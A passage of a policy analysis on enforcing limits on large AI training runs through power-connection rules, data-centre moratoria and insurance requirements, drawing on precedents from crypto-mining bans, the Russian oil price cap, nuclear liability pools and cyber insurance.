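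A November 2022 New York law barred the state's environmental department for two years from issuing new air permits to fossil-fuel power plants that supply cryptocurrency miners on site. A plant that already had a permit could renew it if its mining load didn't grow, and miners could still buy power from the grid. New York had almost 10 percent of American Bitcoin mining in December 2021, according to the Cambridge center. The center's state-level figures end that month, so they can't be used to tell whether the law reduced mining.

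One of the plants at issue was Greenidge, a gas plant on Seneca Lake that powers its own Bitcoin mine. In June 2022, before the law passed, the department refused to renew Greenidge's air permit because of the state's climate targets. The company appealed, and in November 2024 a state court sent the decision back to the department. The plant kept running throughout, long enough for a developer to have finished nine 90-day training runs.

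Texas requires large cryptocurrency miners to register but doesn't refuse them power, so its registry isn't evidence about the effects of refusal. Under Senate Bill 1929, a 2023 law, a mine must register with the state utility commission if it needs more than 75 megawatts and can interrupt at least a tenth of its peak demand. Owners report who they are, where the mine is and how much power it needs, and renew the registration every year. The commission can fine them up to $25,000 a day. Texas adopted the rules through the normal procedure, not the shortcut that ended the federal survey of miners. A licensing agency could copy the registration form.

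### Limits on data centers

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019. Data centers used about 7 percent of the country's electricity in 2020. The government controls most industrial land as well as the permits, so a developer it turned away had few other options on the island. The government ended the pause in January 2022 and held a competition for new capacity. In July 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance. In 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more.

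Much of the demand moved from Singapore across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data center capacity in 2021 and 1,600 megawatts by mid-2024, including sites planned or under construction. Some of these projects would probably have gone there anyway, because land and power are cheaper. Either way, Singapore's pause did little to limit computing in the region.

In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told grid companies to choose among data center applicants by considering whether each was in an area short of power, could supply its own generation or storage, and could cut its demand on request. EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage network, then stopped offering new connections around Dublin and expected the halt to last until 2028.

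Data centers used 14 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2021 and 22 percent in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Their consumption kept growing because existing sites could use more of the power their contracts already allowed. Some developers also turned to the gas network to generate their own electricity. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy requiring new data centers to provide generation or storage to match their demand, on site or nearby. A government would have less leverage over such a site if it later wanted to stop a training run by cutting off grid power.

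British Columbia's newest rule comes closest to a training license condition. In November 2025, the province's legislature passed a bill that lets the cabinet regulate electricity service according to its purpose, including data processing for AI. The *Data Centre Facility and Hydrogen Production Facility Power Supply Regulation* (Government of British Columbia, 2026) defines an AI data center as one that uses at least 10 percent of its electricity for AI, without distinguishing training from serving users.

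The law firm BLG summarizes the limits in *Data centre regulation in British Columbia* (2026). From February 2026, BC Hydro may offer new AI data centers a total of 300 megawatts over two years, plus whatever remains of a 100-megawatt allotment for conventional data centers. The limits for the following year are half as large. No request may exceed 145 megawatts, but an H100 site of that size could still finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 33 days. Only five 53-megawatt training sites would fit within the 300 megawatts, so the total matters more than the cap on each site.

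Applicants compete for BC Hydro's power. They must ask for at least 10 megawatts, post a deposit of 25,000 Canadian dollars per megawatt and be able to cut their demand on 24 hours' notice. BC Hydro scores them on criteria that include cost, local benefits and "data sovereignty". The province could add a training license to the minimum requirements without designing a new procedure. Existing customers must also compete if they want more power or want to change what they use it for, so the owner of a crypto mine would have to apply to convert it to AI.

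The rule is too new to show results. BC Hydro's *Emerging industries connections* page gave mid-September 2026 as the target date for telling applicants the outcome. Projects that were well advanced in the queue can continue under the old process, according to a Government of British Columbia announcement (2026). Neighbouring Alberta limited large new loads to 1,200 megawatts until 2028, and two projects have taken all of it. An applicant rejected in British Columbia might therefore have to generate its own power or go farther than Alberta.

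In New York's latest measure, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026, directing the state's environmental department to pause discretionary permits for large data centers for up to a year (Kosek and Lee, 2026, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*). During the pause, the state will study the effects of data centers and write new standards. The state's grid operator had requests for almost 12 gigawatts in its queue in May, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Bisnow (2026) put the value of the stalled projects at $10 billion in its headline, *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development*.

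The pause applies to incomplete applications for new sites and expansions that "consume or can consume" at least 50 megawatts, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, so an owner can't avoid it by promising to run a 60-megawatt site at 49. Neither the pause nor PJM's 50-megawatt trigger would cover the 90-day run on B200s.

The state legislature had passed a stricter bill on June 4, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The governor issued her order instead of acting on the bill, and Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* said she would probably veto it by the end of the year.

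The order also exempts manufacturing, research, education and health care, according to RCBJ's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers*. If a training limit had a research exemption, nearly every AI developer would try to use it.

### What made the refusals stick

| Measure | What the government withheld | Sites already running | Ways around it, seen or likely |
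|---|---|---|---|
| China, mining, 2021 | Electricity | Lost power | Off-grid dams, hidden mines, moving abroad |
| British Columbia, mining, 2022 | New connections | Unaffected | Declaring another use |
| New York, mining, 2022 | New air permits for on-site fossil power | Could renew but not grow | Buying from the grid |
| Singapore, data centers, 2019 | Approval to build | Unaffected | Building in Johor |
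| Ireland, data centers, 2021 | New connections around Dublin | Could grow within their contracts | Gas-fired power on site |
| British Columbia, data centers, 2026 | New connections beyond a quota | Unaffected unless they expand or change use | On-site power, leaving the province |
| New York, data centers, 2026 | Environmental permits from 50 MW | Unaffected unless they expand | Smaller sites, other states |

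China was the only one of these governments to cut off computers that were already running. It could act within weeks because provincial officials gave orders directly to the electricity companies, and miners had little chance to delay them in court. The other governments protected existing customers, so their restrictions, like a license condition on new connections, didn't reach computers that were already connected.

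Refusals of new connections held up best where developers had nowhere else to apply. BC Hydro is close to a monopoly in British Columbia, and Singapore's government controls the land there. British Columbia's order also survived a lawsuit because the cabinet had statutory authority to issue it. Developers could still move their projects to another jurisdiction.

Good estimates of how much activity moved exist only for China's ban. Estimates of how much continued in secret are much weaker. The Cambridge figures suggest that hidden Chinese mines made up about a fifth of the world's mining in early 2022, but those figures rely on miners' internet addresses, which hidden miners have the most reason to falsify.

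### How far AI training resembles these cases

Like cryptocurrency mining, AI training needs large amounts of electricity day and night and tends to go where power is cheap and reliable. George and colleagues point out that AI data centers are harder to move than mines, which often run in shipping containers, because they need advanced cooling and fast fiber connections. But a developer that loses power in one country can move its training without moving any hardware, by renting chips in another country from a cloud company that has enough to spare.

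AI chips also have more uses than Bitcoin machines, which can do little except mine. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum mostly used graphics processors, and when Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining in September 2022, they immediately moved some of those processors to other currencies. George and colleagues roughly estimate that this offset about 30 percent of the drop. If a government banned only unlicensed training, owners could likewise use their chips to serve AI models to users. They would lose less money by obeying, but the cluster would remain ready to train again.

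Operating in secret would be harder for an AI developer than for a cryptocurrency miner. A miner with a hundred machines in a shed can join a pool and earn a small but steady income. A 10^26 FLOP training run needs thousands of AI chips working together, and the developer gets no finished model until the run is done. The share of AI training that continued in secret would therefore probably be smaller than the share of Chinese mining that did.

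Leading AI developers are also few and well known. Officials looking for anyone who might be planning a 10^26 FLOP run can start with a short list of companies, whereas the Chinese provinces had to search for miners they had never heard of. But these companies can afford to sue, lobby and build their own power plants. Losing a cheap electricity supply can put a miner out of business because power is usually its largest running cost, while an AI data center would only be inconvenienced by paying more for another source, since power is a small part of its total cost.

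The price of the chips gives developers another reason to resist. At $25,000 each, the 32,500 H100s for the 90-day run would cost about $810 million. Spread over five years, the owner would lose about $14 million a month whether or not the chips had power. A company in that position would soon move the chips, rent them out or go to court.

When companies move activity abroad, they also weaken a training limit more than a climate policy, which still reduces emissions if the moves cancel only part of its effect. If one developer moves an unlicensed run abroad and completes it, the limit has failed for that model, and the developer can send copies back over the internet.

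## What insurance a data center needs and how it could be tied to a license

Insurance matters to a developer mainly when a lender insists on it, so using it to enforce limits on AI training works better against a developer in debt than against a company with enough cash to replace damaged property itself.

### The policies a project buys

Builders' risk insurance pays for damage to an unfinished project from fire, storms and similar causes. Most of these policies cover the building but not the computers that go into it, according to ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured*. Developers often add delay-in-startup cover, which replaces lost income if insured damage postpones the opening. On a very large campus, the lost rent can almost equal the cost of construction, so insurers offer much lower limits when a developer asks for this cover.

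When the building is substantially complete, an operating property policy takes over. The building and the chips often have different owners and therefore different policies. According to Amwins, an insurance broker, a developer usually borrows to pay for the building, power and cooling, its tenant pays for the computers, and the insurance is split the same way. Data Center Frontier's *From Uptime to Resilience* cites an estimate by the insurer Zurich that a 100-megawatt AI site costs $900 million to $1.5 billion without computers, which add another $2.5 billion or more. A rule that applied only to the building's policy would leave out most of the site's value and might not affect the company that decides what the chips compute.

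Standard property policies typically don't cover a pump or transformer that breaks down on its own, so owners also buy equipment breakdown cover. The law firm Bracewell's *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims Difficulty* (2026) warns that one such failure can spread through the whole site and that the two policies may leave a gap in coverage.

Business interruption insurance replaces income lost while a site is shut down. It may be the most important cover for data center owners, according to *Evolving Data Center Landscape Requires Insurer Innovation*, a report by AM Best, which rates insurers. Rosanes (2026) reports in *AM Best warns P&C insurers to rethink data center coverage* that brokers have received requests for $1 billion to $2 billion of this cover at single sites. But it generally pays only if physical damage caused the shutdown, and Wood (2026) points out in *The data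 center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* that outages rarely meet that test. If a utility disconnected a site over an unlicensed training run, the owner would probably have no claim, because there would be no physical damage. A developer that only trains its own models also needs this cover less, because it has few sales to lose.

General liability insurance pays for injuries and property damage that a data center causes to others. AM Best thinks neighbors could sue over the strain on power and water supplies (Frank, 2026, *Data centers’ insurance needs ‘may be difficult to meet,’ report says*). Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, covers mistakes in a service. It extends to data centers that maintain servers for customers, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, so a company that rents out chips would want it too.

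### What lenders require

The data center itself is the lender's security for the loan, and it would be worth little after a fire. Allianz Commercial calls comprehensive insurance a prerequisite for financing many large AI projects in *Data center boom ushers in a new era of infrastructure risks* (2026). The loan agreement typically requires the borrower to keep certain policies in force, name the lender on them and send proof every year.

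CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025), for a loan to a subsidiary of the chip-rental company, shows that lenders ask about more than insurance. The agreement has sections on insurance, compliance with laws, inspections, GPU clusters and serial numbers. Before the amendment took effect, lenders could also require a certificate naming the borrower's ultimate owners, information a utility often lacks.

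If cover lapses, the borrower usually has to tell the lender, who can stop advancing money and buy a replacement policy at the borrower's expense. If the borrower doesn't restore cover within any grace period, often about 30 days, the lapse becomes a default. The lender can then raise the interest rate, demand immediate repayment and seize the site if the borrower can't pay. A legal ban on insuring the site would make this worse for the borrower, because the lender couldn't buy a replacement policy either.

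Lenders don't have to use these powers. CoreWeave's lenders amended their agreement five times in less than 17 months, and one amendment included a limited waiver. A lender would often rather renegotiate than take over a data center. Here the obvious compromise is for the borrower to stop the training run, which is also what the licensing agency wants.

Two common clauses could make lenders less likely to act against a borrower. Some loan agreements excuse a borrower who can't find insurance on reasonable terms, and a borrower could argue that the ban has made insurance unavailable. Property policies also often promise to pay the lender even if the borrower has broken the policy's conditions, so the lender would have less reason to act if an insurer voided only the borrower's cover. The licensing law would have to override both clauses. However, once unlicensed training is illegal, a borrower's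 promise to comply with laws may give lenders grounds to act without any insurance rule.

### How much insurance is available

The largest data centers are worth more than insurers will cover. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* puts the insurable value of the largest sites at $20 billion to $30 billion each. The reinsurer Swiss Re estimates that construction alone can cost $20 billion and that servers and chips can double the total (Cueto, 2026, *AI data centers face mounting insurance risks, Swiss Re warns*). An S&P analyst told ENR that insurance covers "only a third, maybe at best half" of a very large campus.

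Snape reports in *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers* that a $10 billion policy limit requires 40 or more insurers, because even Munich Re offers only about $250 million of its own capacity per construction project. Sedat Kunt of the broker Marsh told ENR that limits for the largest data centers usually fall between $1.5 billion and $3.5 billion, and that he knew of only three above $5 billion. Brokers have assembled standing programs so that they don't have to recruit dozens of insurers for every project. The table uses figures from ENR, Aon (2026) and Compute Law Blog's *Operational insurance for AI data centers*, a guide by a law student.

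| Program | Stage covered | Largest limit reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aon Data Center Lifecycle | Construction and operation | $5 billion |
| Willis Digital Infrastructure Protector | Construction and operation | More than $3 billion |
| Marsh Nimbus | Construction, including delay in startup | $2.7 billion |
| CRC Group and Insurisk | Construction, property and liability | $500 million |

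Not everyone agrees that there is a shortage. AM Best says that data centers need more cover than property and casualty insurers have ever experienced. Willis, a broker, replied in July that the market could supply up to $15 billion for one large risk and that many owners buy too much (Risk & Insurance, *Data Centers Are Overbuying Insurance*, 2026). However, Willis sells the risk analysis that it recommends instead of more cover, and $15 billion is well below the value of the largest sites. In November, *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) still put the uninsured share of the largest campuses at up to half.

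Insurers and lenders disagree about how much cover a data center's owner needs. Insurers base coverage limits on the probable maximum loss, an engineer's estimate of the most that one fire or tornado could destroy. This is often much less than the value of the campus, because the buildings stand apart. Lenders would prefer cover for the full value, but often can't get it.

Builders' risk insurance costs 15 to 50 cents a year per $100 of project value, according to Compute Law Blog. By Zurich's estimates, the building and equipment for a 53-megawatt site, without computers, would cost about $480 million to $800 million, so the premium would be $0.7 million to $4 million a year. Delay-in-startup cover can cost two or three times as much per dollar insured. Insurance can take up to 10 percent of a development budget, according to CRE Daily's *Data Centers Face Insurance Strain As Development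 Surges*, but that much higher figure presumably includes other policies and several years of premiums.

### Proof of insurance as a permit condition

"Insurance compliance" could mean that a data center owner has to show proof of insurance to get a building permit, a grid connection or the training license. This design and the others below are only ideas.

The owner's broker would fill in a certificate listing the policies, their limits and their expiry dates. An official would check it before issuing the permit and again each year. If the cover lapsed, the insurer would notify the permit office, which could suspend the permit.

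A fire insurance requirement would enforce a limit on training only if the law also required the policy to end cover when the site hosts an unlicensed run, because a certificate of fire insurance contains no information about training. If the law demanded cover for the full replacement value, the largest campuses couldn't comply even with a license, because nobody sells that much cover. They could meet a requirement based on probable maximum loss, but an official would have to judge whether the engineer's estimate of that loss was honest.

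### A ban on covering unlicensed sites

A legislature could instead forbid insurers to cover a site that hosts an unlicensed training run. Before issuing or renewing a policy, the insurer would look up the site's license or declaration in the licensing agency's records. Between renewals, it would act on notices from the agency, so it wouldn't have to detect training itself. The owner of a site that hosted an unlicensed run would lose its cover and probably breach its loan agreement. If an insurer ignored a notice, its regulator could fine it or revoke its permission to sell insurance.

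Policies usually renew once a year, so a 90-day training run could start and finish between checks. State laws often restrict an insurer's right to cancel a commercial policy before it expires, so the ban would have to create a new ground for cancellation. A federal ban would also have to state explicitly that it applies to insurance, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 generally protects state insurance law from federal statutes that don't specifically concern insurance.

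At a site with 40 insurers, one usually negotiates the terms and the others follow. The law could require this lead insurer and the broker to check the license, and forbid the others to join without their confirmation. A developer evading the ban at a $10 billion campus would have to find dozens of willing insurers. The building for a 53-megawatt training run might need only two to four insurers of Munich Re's capacity, which would make the ban easier to evade there.

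The law would also have to specify which policies it bans. A ban on insuring a training run would do little, because property insurers cover buildings and equipment. A ban on insuring the whole site would take fire cover away from the landlord and perhaps other tenants. The best target is probably the policy on the chips, because the chips' owner can find out who is using them. Liability insurance and workers' compensation should stay in force, since they pay people who get hurt.

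Some insurers may have a reason to resist canceling a data center's cover. AM Best notes that insurers may also have money in data centers through private loans. An insurer that canceled a borrower's cover could damage its own investment.

### Clauses about breaking the law

Insurers could try to enforce the limit through policy wording, but ordinary clauses are unreliable for this. One such clause is a warranty, a promise in the policy that, for example, the owner will comply with all laws. Under older English law, a breach ended the insurer's duty to pay even if it had nothing to do with the loss. Since the Insurance Act 2015, a breach generally suspends cover only until the policyholder corrects it. The insurer also can't normally refuse a claim over a breach that couldn't have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. The test in New York is similarly whether the breach materially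 increased the risk. An unlicensed training run doesn't make a tornado more likely, so an insurer that cited the run to refuse a tornado claim could well lose in court.

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce insurance on illegal activity, but not consistently. In *Green Earth Wellness Center v. Atain Specialty Insurance* (2016), a federal court in Colorado declined to void a cannabis business's property policy even though federal law prohibited the drug. The insurer had known it was covering a cannabis business.

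Sanctions clauses are a better model. Many international policies suspend cover automatically when providing it would violate sanctions. A licensing law could require a similar clause suspending cover for any site the agency lists. Cover would then stop on the day a site was listed, without a notice period or a dispute over what caused a loss.

### Compulsory cover for catastrophic harm

Some legal scholars have proposed a liability mandate, which would require developers to insure against the harm their models might do to others. An underwriter would examine the developer's safety tests, security and plans before offering a policy. The licensing agency would check the policy's limit and exclusions before granting the license. If the policy lapsed during training, the agency could suspend the license, which would make the rest of the run unlawful.

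Existing policies would often be unsuitable. Most AI risks still fall under general policies that don't mention AI, but insurers have begun to exclude these risks. According to Compute Law Blog, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms, published three optional exclusions for generative AI in 2025. The broadest removes all general liability cover for injury or damage arising from generative AI. There are no public data on how many insurers use these exclusions. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for executives' and professional liability, which removes cover for any claim attributable to the "use, deployment, or development" of AI. That would include training. A mandate would have to forbid such exclusions in any policy that counts toward a license.

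These exclusions generally don't affect fire insurance, so they put no pressure on a developer that only needs to satisfy its lender. They also apply whether or not a training run has a license.

Armilla sells liability insurance, backed by Lloyd's of London syndicates, for losses from an AI model's false outputs or declining performance, and Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of AI systems since 2018. A model that could help someone start an epidemic is harder to insure, because the damage could exceed any coverage limit insurers would offer and they have few past losses to base a price on.

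A model may also cause harm years after training, when the developer no longer needs the training license or the insurance tied to it. The law would have to require prepaid cover for later claims, or make the right to use the model depend on keeping the policy. Underwriters might make licensed developers more careful, but unlicensed developers could ignore the insurance mandate, so someone else would have to stop those who never applied for a license.

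### A $10 billion campus with and without debt

At Zurich's prices, a campus that costs $10 billion including chips would have a capacity of about 250 megawatts. If a single loan covered 74 percent of that cost at 7 percent interest, the developer would owe $7.4 billion and pay about $518 million a year in interest. Builders' risk insurance at the rates above would cost $15 million to $50 million a year. The loan terms come from Applied Digital's *7.000% Senior Secured Notes Due 2031 Indenture* (2026), which uses 74 percent as a cap when the company borrows for additional projects. Investors had demanded 10 percent on the same project six months earlier, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave’s borrowing costs just fell from 10% to 7%*.

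If the agency tells the insurers that the campus is hosting an unlicensed run, the insurers give 30 days' notice that they are ending the cover. The loan allows another 30 days to replace it, but no lawful insurer will sell a policy. After those 60 days, the lenders can demand repayment of the whole $7.4 billion, and the developer could lose the site and the $2.6 billion of its own money invested in it. That is a much greater threat than a penalty rate two percentage points higher, which would add only $12 million a month.

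An insurance requirement would act slowly compared with the length of a training run. Under the earlier assumptions, 250 megawatts of H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 19 days, before the insurance had ended, so the requirement could only deter a run of that size. A 10^27 FLOP run would take about 190 days, and the lenders could intervene about a third of the way through if the agency had acted on the first day. The ban would also have to continue after training ends. Otherwise, the developer could finish its run, report that the site was now lawful and buy insurance again before the loan went into default.

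A cash-rich developer that owns the same campus without a loan has much less to fear from being uninsured. It would save the premium and bear any large loss itself. Marsh would start with a $2.5 billion limit for a $10 billion project, which is a rough guide to the damage one event might do. Snape reports that the five largest cloud providers expected to spend around $600 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A $2.5 billion loss would be about 2 percent of their average spending that year, and the chance of a major fire or tornado during a 19-day run is very small.

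### Captives and foreign insurers

Large technology companies already insure much of their own risk. S&P Global Ratings expects them to keep covering a significant share of it through captive insurers, which are insurance companies they own. Snape compares this with oil companies such as ExxonMobil, which insured deepwater projects themselves when the market couldn't. A captive can issue a policy and a certificate like any other insurer, but it isn't independent of the developer. If a permit required proof of insurance, the law would have to specify whether a captive's policy counts.

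Many captives are in places such as Vermont, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands. An American regulator has little direct power over a captive in Bermuda, but may have power over the companies it depends on. Captives often buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and may need a licensed American insurer to issue the policy and pass the risk on to them. A ban should cover both reinsuring captives and issuing policies for them.

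A developer with debt would have less opportunity to avoid a ban by using a foreign insurer. Munich Re, Zurich and the Lloyd's syndicates want American business and would probably obey an American ban. An obscure insurer that didn't care about the American market might still sell a policy, but lenders commonly require insurers to have a good rating from AM Best or a similar agency. A state would have more trouble than Congress in restricting insurance bought elsewhere. In *State Board of Insurance v. Todd Shipyards* (1962), the Supreme Court refused to let Texas tax insurance on property in Texas that a company had bought entirely outside the state. A state could avoid some of that difficulty by penalizing the owner for operating the site instead of regulating the insurer.

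### What underwriters inspect

Property underwriters assess what could destroy the equipment. Fire accounts for well over half the cost of the data center claims that Allianz Commercial analyzed, and water damage is the most frequent cause of claims. The insurer FM Global recently raised its recommended fire resistance for certain walls from one hour to two because of lithium-ion batteries in server racks. These risks don't depend on what the chips compute, and an underwriter who asked about that could check the answer no better than a landlord could.

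To set a coverage limit, underwriters need the value of the chips, so they usually have to know roughly how many there are and which model. An agency could compare those figures with a chip registry. If a developer had registered 5,000 H100s at a site but insured 30,000, the agency would have a reason to inspect. A developer that lied to its insurer to hide the difference could be denied payment after a fire.

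Insurance data could also help an agency find sites that never filed a declaration. Verisk, a data company that serves insurers, announced in *New resource provides building-level information* that it sells such information on more than 2,500 American data centers. It built the database to show where insured property is concentrated, but an agency could buy the data and look for addresses missing from its own records. The values and chip counts in individual policies are confidential, so the agency would need legal authority to demand them.

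## How well insurers have enforced public rules

No government has used data center insurance to enforce a limit on computing, but governments have relied on insurers to enforce other rules. Tanker insurers help enforce the price cap on Russian oil, and nuclear insurers inspect reactors. American officials once hoped that cyber insurers would get companies to secure their networks.

### Tankers and the price of Russian oil

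A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil needs a certificate showing that an insurer will pay for a spill. Under a 1992 convention, the insurer confirms the cover to the country where the ship is registered, and that country issues the certificate. Port officials can turn away a ship without one. Most shipowners buy this cover from protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by their policyholders. The 12 clubs of the International Group insure about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, share large claims and buy reinsurance together.

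Nearly all of this business depends on countries that sanction Russia, so those countries could influence oil sales they had no part in. Since December 5, 2022, companies in the G7, the EU and Australia have been allowed to ship, insure or finance Russian crude bound for other countries only if it sells at or below a price cap, which began at $60 a barrel. The governments wanted Russia to earn less from each barrel but keep exporting, because losing its oil would have raised prices everywhere.

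An insurer usually doesn't know what a cargo sold for. The rules made traders keep the invoices and let insurers rely on an attestation, a signed statement from the shipowner that it wouldn't carry oil sold above the cap. The shipowner relied on statements from its customers. An insurer that accepted a false attestation in good faith was generally safe from punishment. At first one attestation could cover a whole policy year, but from early 2024 the governments wanted one for each cargo. Relying on attestations cost insurers little, but a trader could evade the cap with a false invoice, or by selling the oil under the cap and overcharging for freight.

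Many shipowners left the International Group's clubs. Buyers, often newly formed companies, acquired old tankers and insured them in Russia, with obscure companies elsewhere, or not at all. In 2024 the Group told a British parliamentary committee that about 800 tankers had left since the cap began, and that the cap looked increasingly unenforceable. India, one of the largest buyers of Russian oil, accepted certificates from several Russian insurers at its ports. Norwegian authorities found that a company called Ro Marine had issued certificates to tankers in this "shadow fleet" without permission to sell insurance. By February 2026 only a little over a third of Russia's oil exports still used Western tankers and services, according to Kiprinform's *EU weighs ban on maritime services for Russian crude exports* (2026).

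The cap's effect on prices is hard to isolate because the EU stopped importing Russian crude by sea on the day the cap began. In January 2023, Urals, Russia's main export grade, sold for roughly $30 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark. A year later the gap was about half as large. By July 2023 Urals had risen above the $60 cap, so a cargo sold at the market price could no longer legally use Western insurance. Export volumes changed little, as the governments had intended.

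Russian oil prices fell again in late 2025. Komersant's *New limits from February* reported discounts of up to $26 a barrel at Black Sea ports and a 49 percent drop in Russia's December oil and gas revenue from a year earlier. But the United States had sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies in October, and oil was getting cheaper worldwide, so the cap explains only part of the drop. According to the European Commission's *Average market price for Russian crude oil* (2026), Urals averaged $51.90 a barrel between mid-July and mid-December 2025. The EU's cap was $47.60 for most of that period, so much of the oil was probably selling for more than the limit above which European insurers couldn't lawfully cover it.

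### The oil rules in late 2026

The EU has lowered its price cap on Russian oil twice, to $47.60 a barrel in September 2025 and to $44.10 in February 2026, as Interfax's *EU to lower price cap on Russian oil* (2026) reported. Britain also adopted the $44.10 cap, with a transition period for older contracts, according to Interfax's *EU to lower price cap on Russian oil from $47 to $44.10/barrel* (2026). That figure comes from a formula that sets the cap every six months at 15 percent below the recent average price of Urals crude.

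Then war with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz pushed oil prices up. The formula would have raised the cap in July by more than $10, according to S&P Global, or to at least $65, according to Euromaidan Press' *Europe weighs freezing Russia's oil price cap*. The EU instead froze it at $44.10 through July 2027 (Brooks and Harris, 2026, *An update on Europe's Russia sanctions*). A $65 cap would imply an average Urals price of about $76. At that price, few cargoes of Russian crude could get European insurance under a $44.10 cap without false papers.

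In February the Commission had already asked member states to ban all maritime services for Russian crude, including insurance. Euronews (2026) reported that Greece and Malta, whose companies serve the trade, refused to go ahead without the G7. Liboreiro's *EU agrees fresh sanctions on Russia* (2026) reports that the ban was still on hold when the EU adopted its April sanctions, while the United States was easing its own. The ban remained politically stalled in August, according to Liboreiro's *Sanction in limbo*. Insurers can't withhold a service worldwide if their governments disagree about whether they should.

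The EU has increasingly targeted individual ships. By mid-December 2025 it had sanctioned 559 vessels in the shadow fleet, according to a Ukrainian government publication, *Sanctions monitoring report November 2025* (2025). In November 2026 it also sanctioned owners, managers and insurers that support the fleet (Schuler, *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions*, 2026). A week later the Commission proposed banning all tankers insured in Russia and listing more than 70 additional vessels (Xinhua, *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia*, 2026).

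All 27 member states would have to approve that package. FleetLeaks' *EU Proposes Ban on Russia-Insured Oil Tankers* (2026) notes that the Commission hasn't defined "insured in Russia". It cites the KSE Institute, a Kyiv research organization, which found Russian insurance for only 52 of the 166 shadow-fleet tankers it tracked in August. An S&P Global analysis found no Russian-insured oil or chemical tankers among ships unloading in the Netherlands in November, and an S&P analyst expects the ban to have little immediate effect.

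### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, American utilities didn't want to build nuclear plants without liability insurance, and insurers were reluctant to sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made this insurance compulsory and limited what the industry could owe after an accident. Insurers then pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers.

Today a reactor owner must prove to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it has this cover. The pool insures each site for $500 million. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total more than $16 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress would decide how to handle any further damage.

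According to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each premium to the results. Trout thinks the pool's monopoly helps, because no competitor can take a customer that the pool has just spent money making safer. The shared second layer also gives owners a reason to care about one another's safety.

Nuclear insurers' contribution to safety is hard to measure because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant, and their insurance pool has faced only one major accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which it paid about $71 million. The blogger aashishreddy writes that reactor designs were fairly stable and could fail only in physically limited ways, which made their risk easier to model than that of a fast-changing AI system.

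Price-Anderson also requires reactor owners to carry insurance to get a license, whereas a ban on covering unlicensed AI sites would stop owners from buying insurance until they were licensed. The nuclear insurance pool inspects owners who have applied for permission to operate, and it has never had to find a reactor operating in secret.

### Cyber insurance

In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the market for cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions work and give discounts to companies that took them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers paid for losses from cyberattacks but did little to prevent them.

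Insurers mostly assess a customer by questionnaire. They ask, for example, whether a company encrypts its data and uses multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. A company can truthfully answer yes and still leave some old accounts unprotected. If it gives a wrong answer, nobody may notice until the company makes a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers said it had discovered after a ransomware attack that the company didn't use multi-factor authentication as widely as it had stated. The two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy.

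Insurers also lacked good data on losses. For years companies had to report stolen personal data but could keep most other attacks secret, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). An insurer's own claims files may not show which safeguards failed, because the lawyers that insurers supply after an attack sometimes prefer not to record this in case victims use it in court.

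Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A company that spends more on security rarely pays less for insurance, so the premium gives it little reason to improve.

Trout points out that cyber insurers have still made money. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion, yet claims that year came to only 32.4 percent of cyber premiums in the United States. He blames the pandemic for the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021, although Schwarcz and Wolff date the ransomware surge from 2019. An insurer can also predict its customers' total losses accurately without knowing which customers are careless.

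Some evidence suggests that insurers improved security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness about cyber risk with making multi-factor authentication standard. Requiring that safeguard is easy, but checking that a customer has installed it everywhere takes an engineer. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a system for verifying customers' safeguards.

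### Trout's case for a narrow mandate

People tend to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage, which economists call moral hazard. Trout asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which his post for the Institute for Law & AI lists among startups competing to help insurers price AI risk. His employer could therefore gain from the policy he recommends, though it didn't fund the research.

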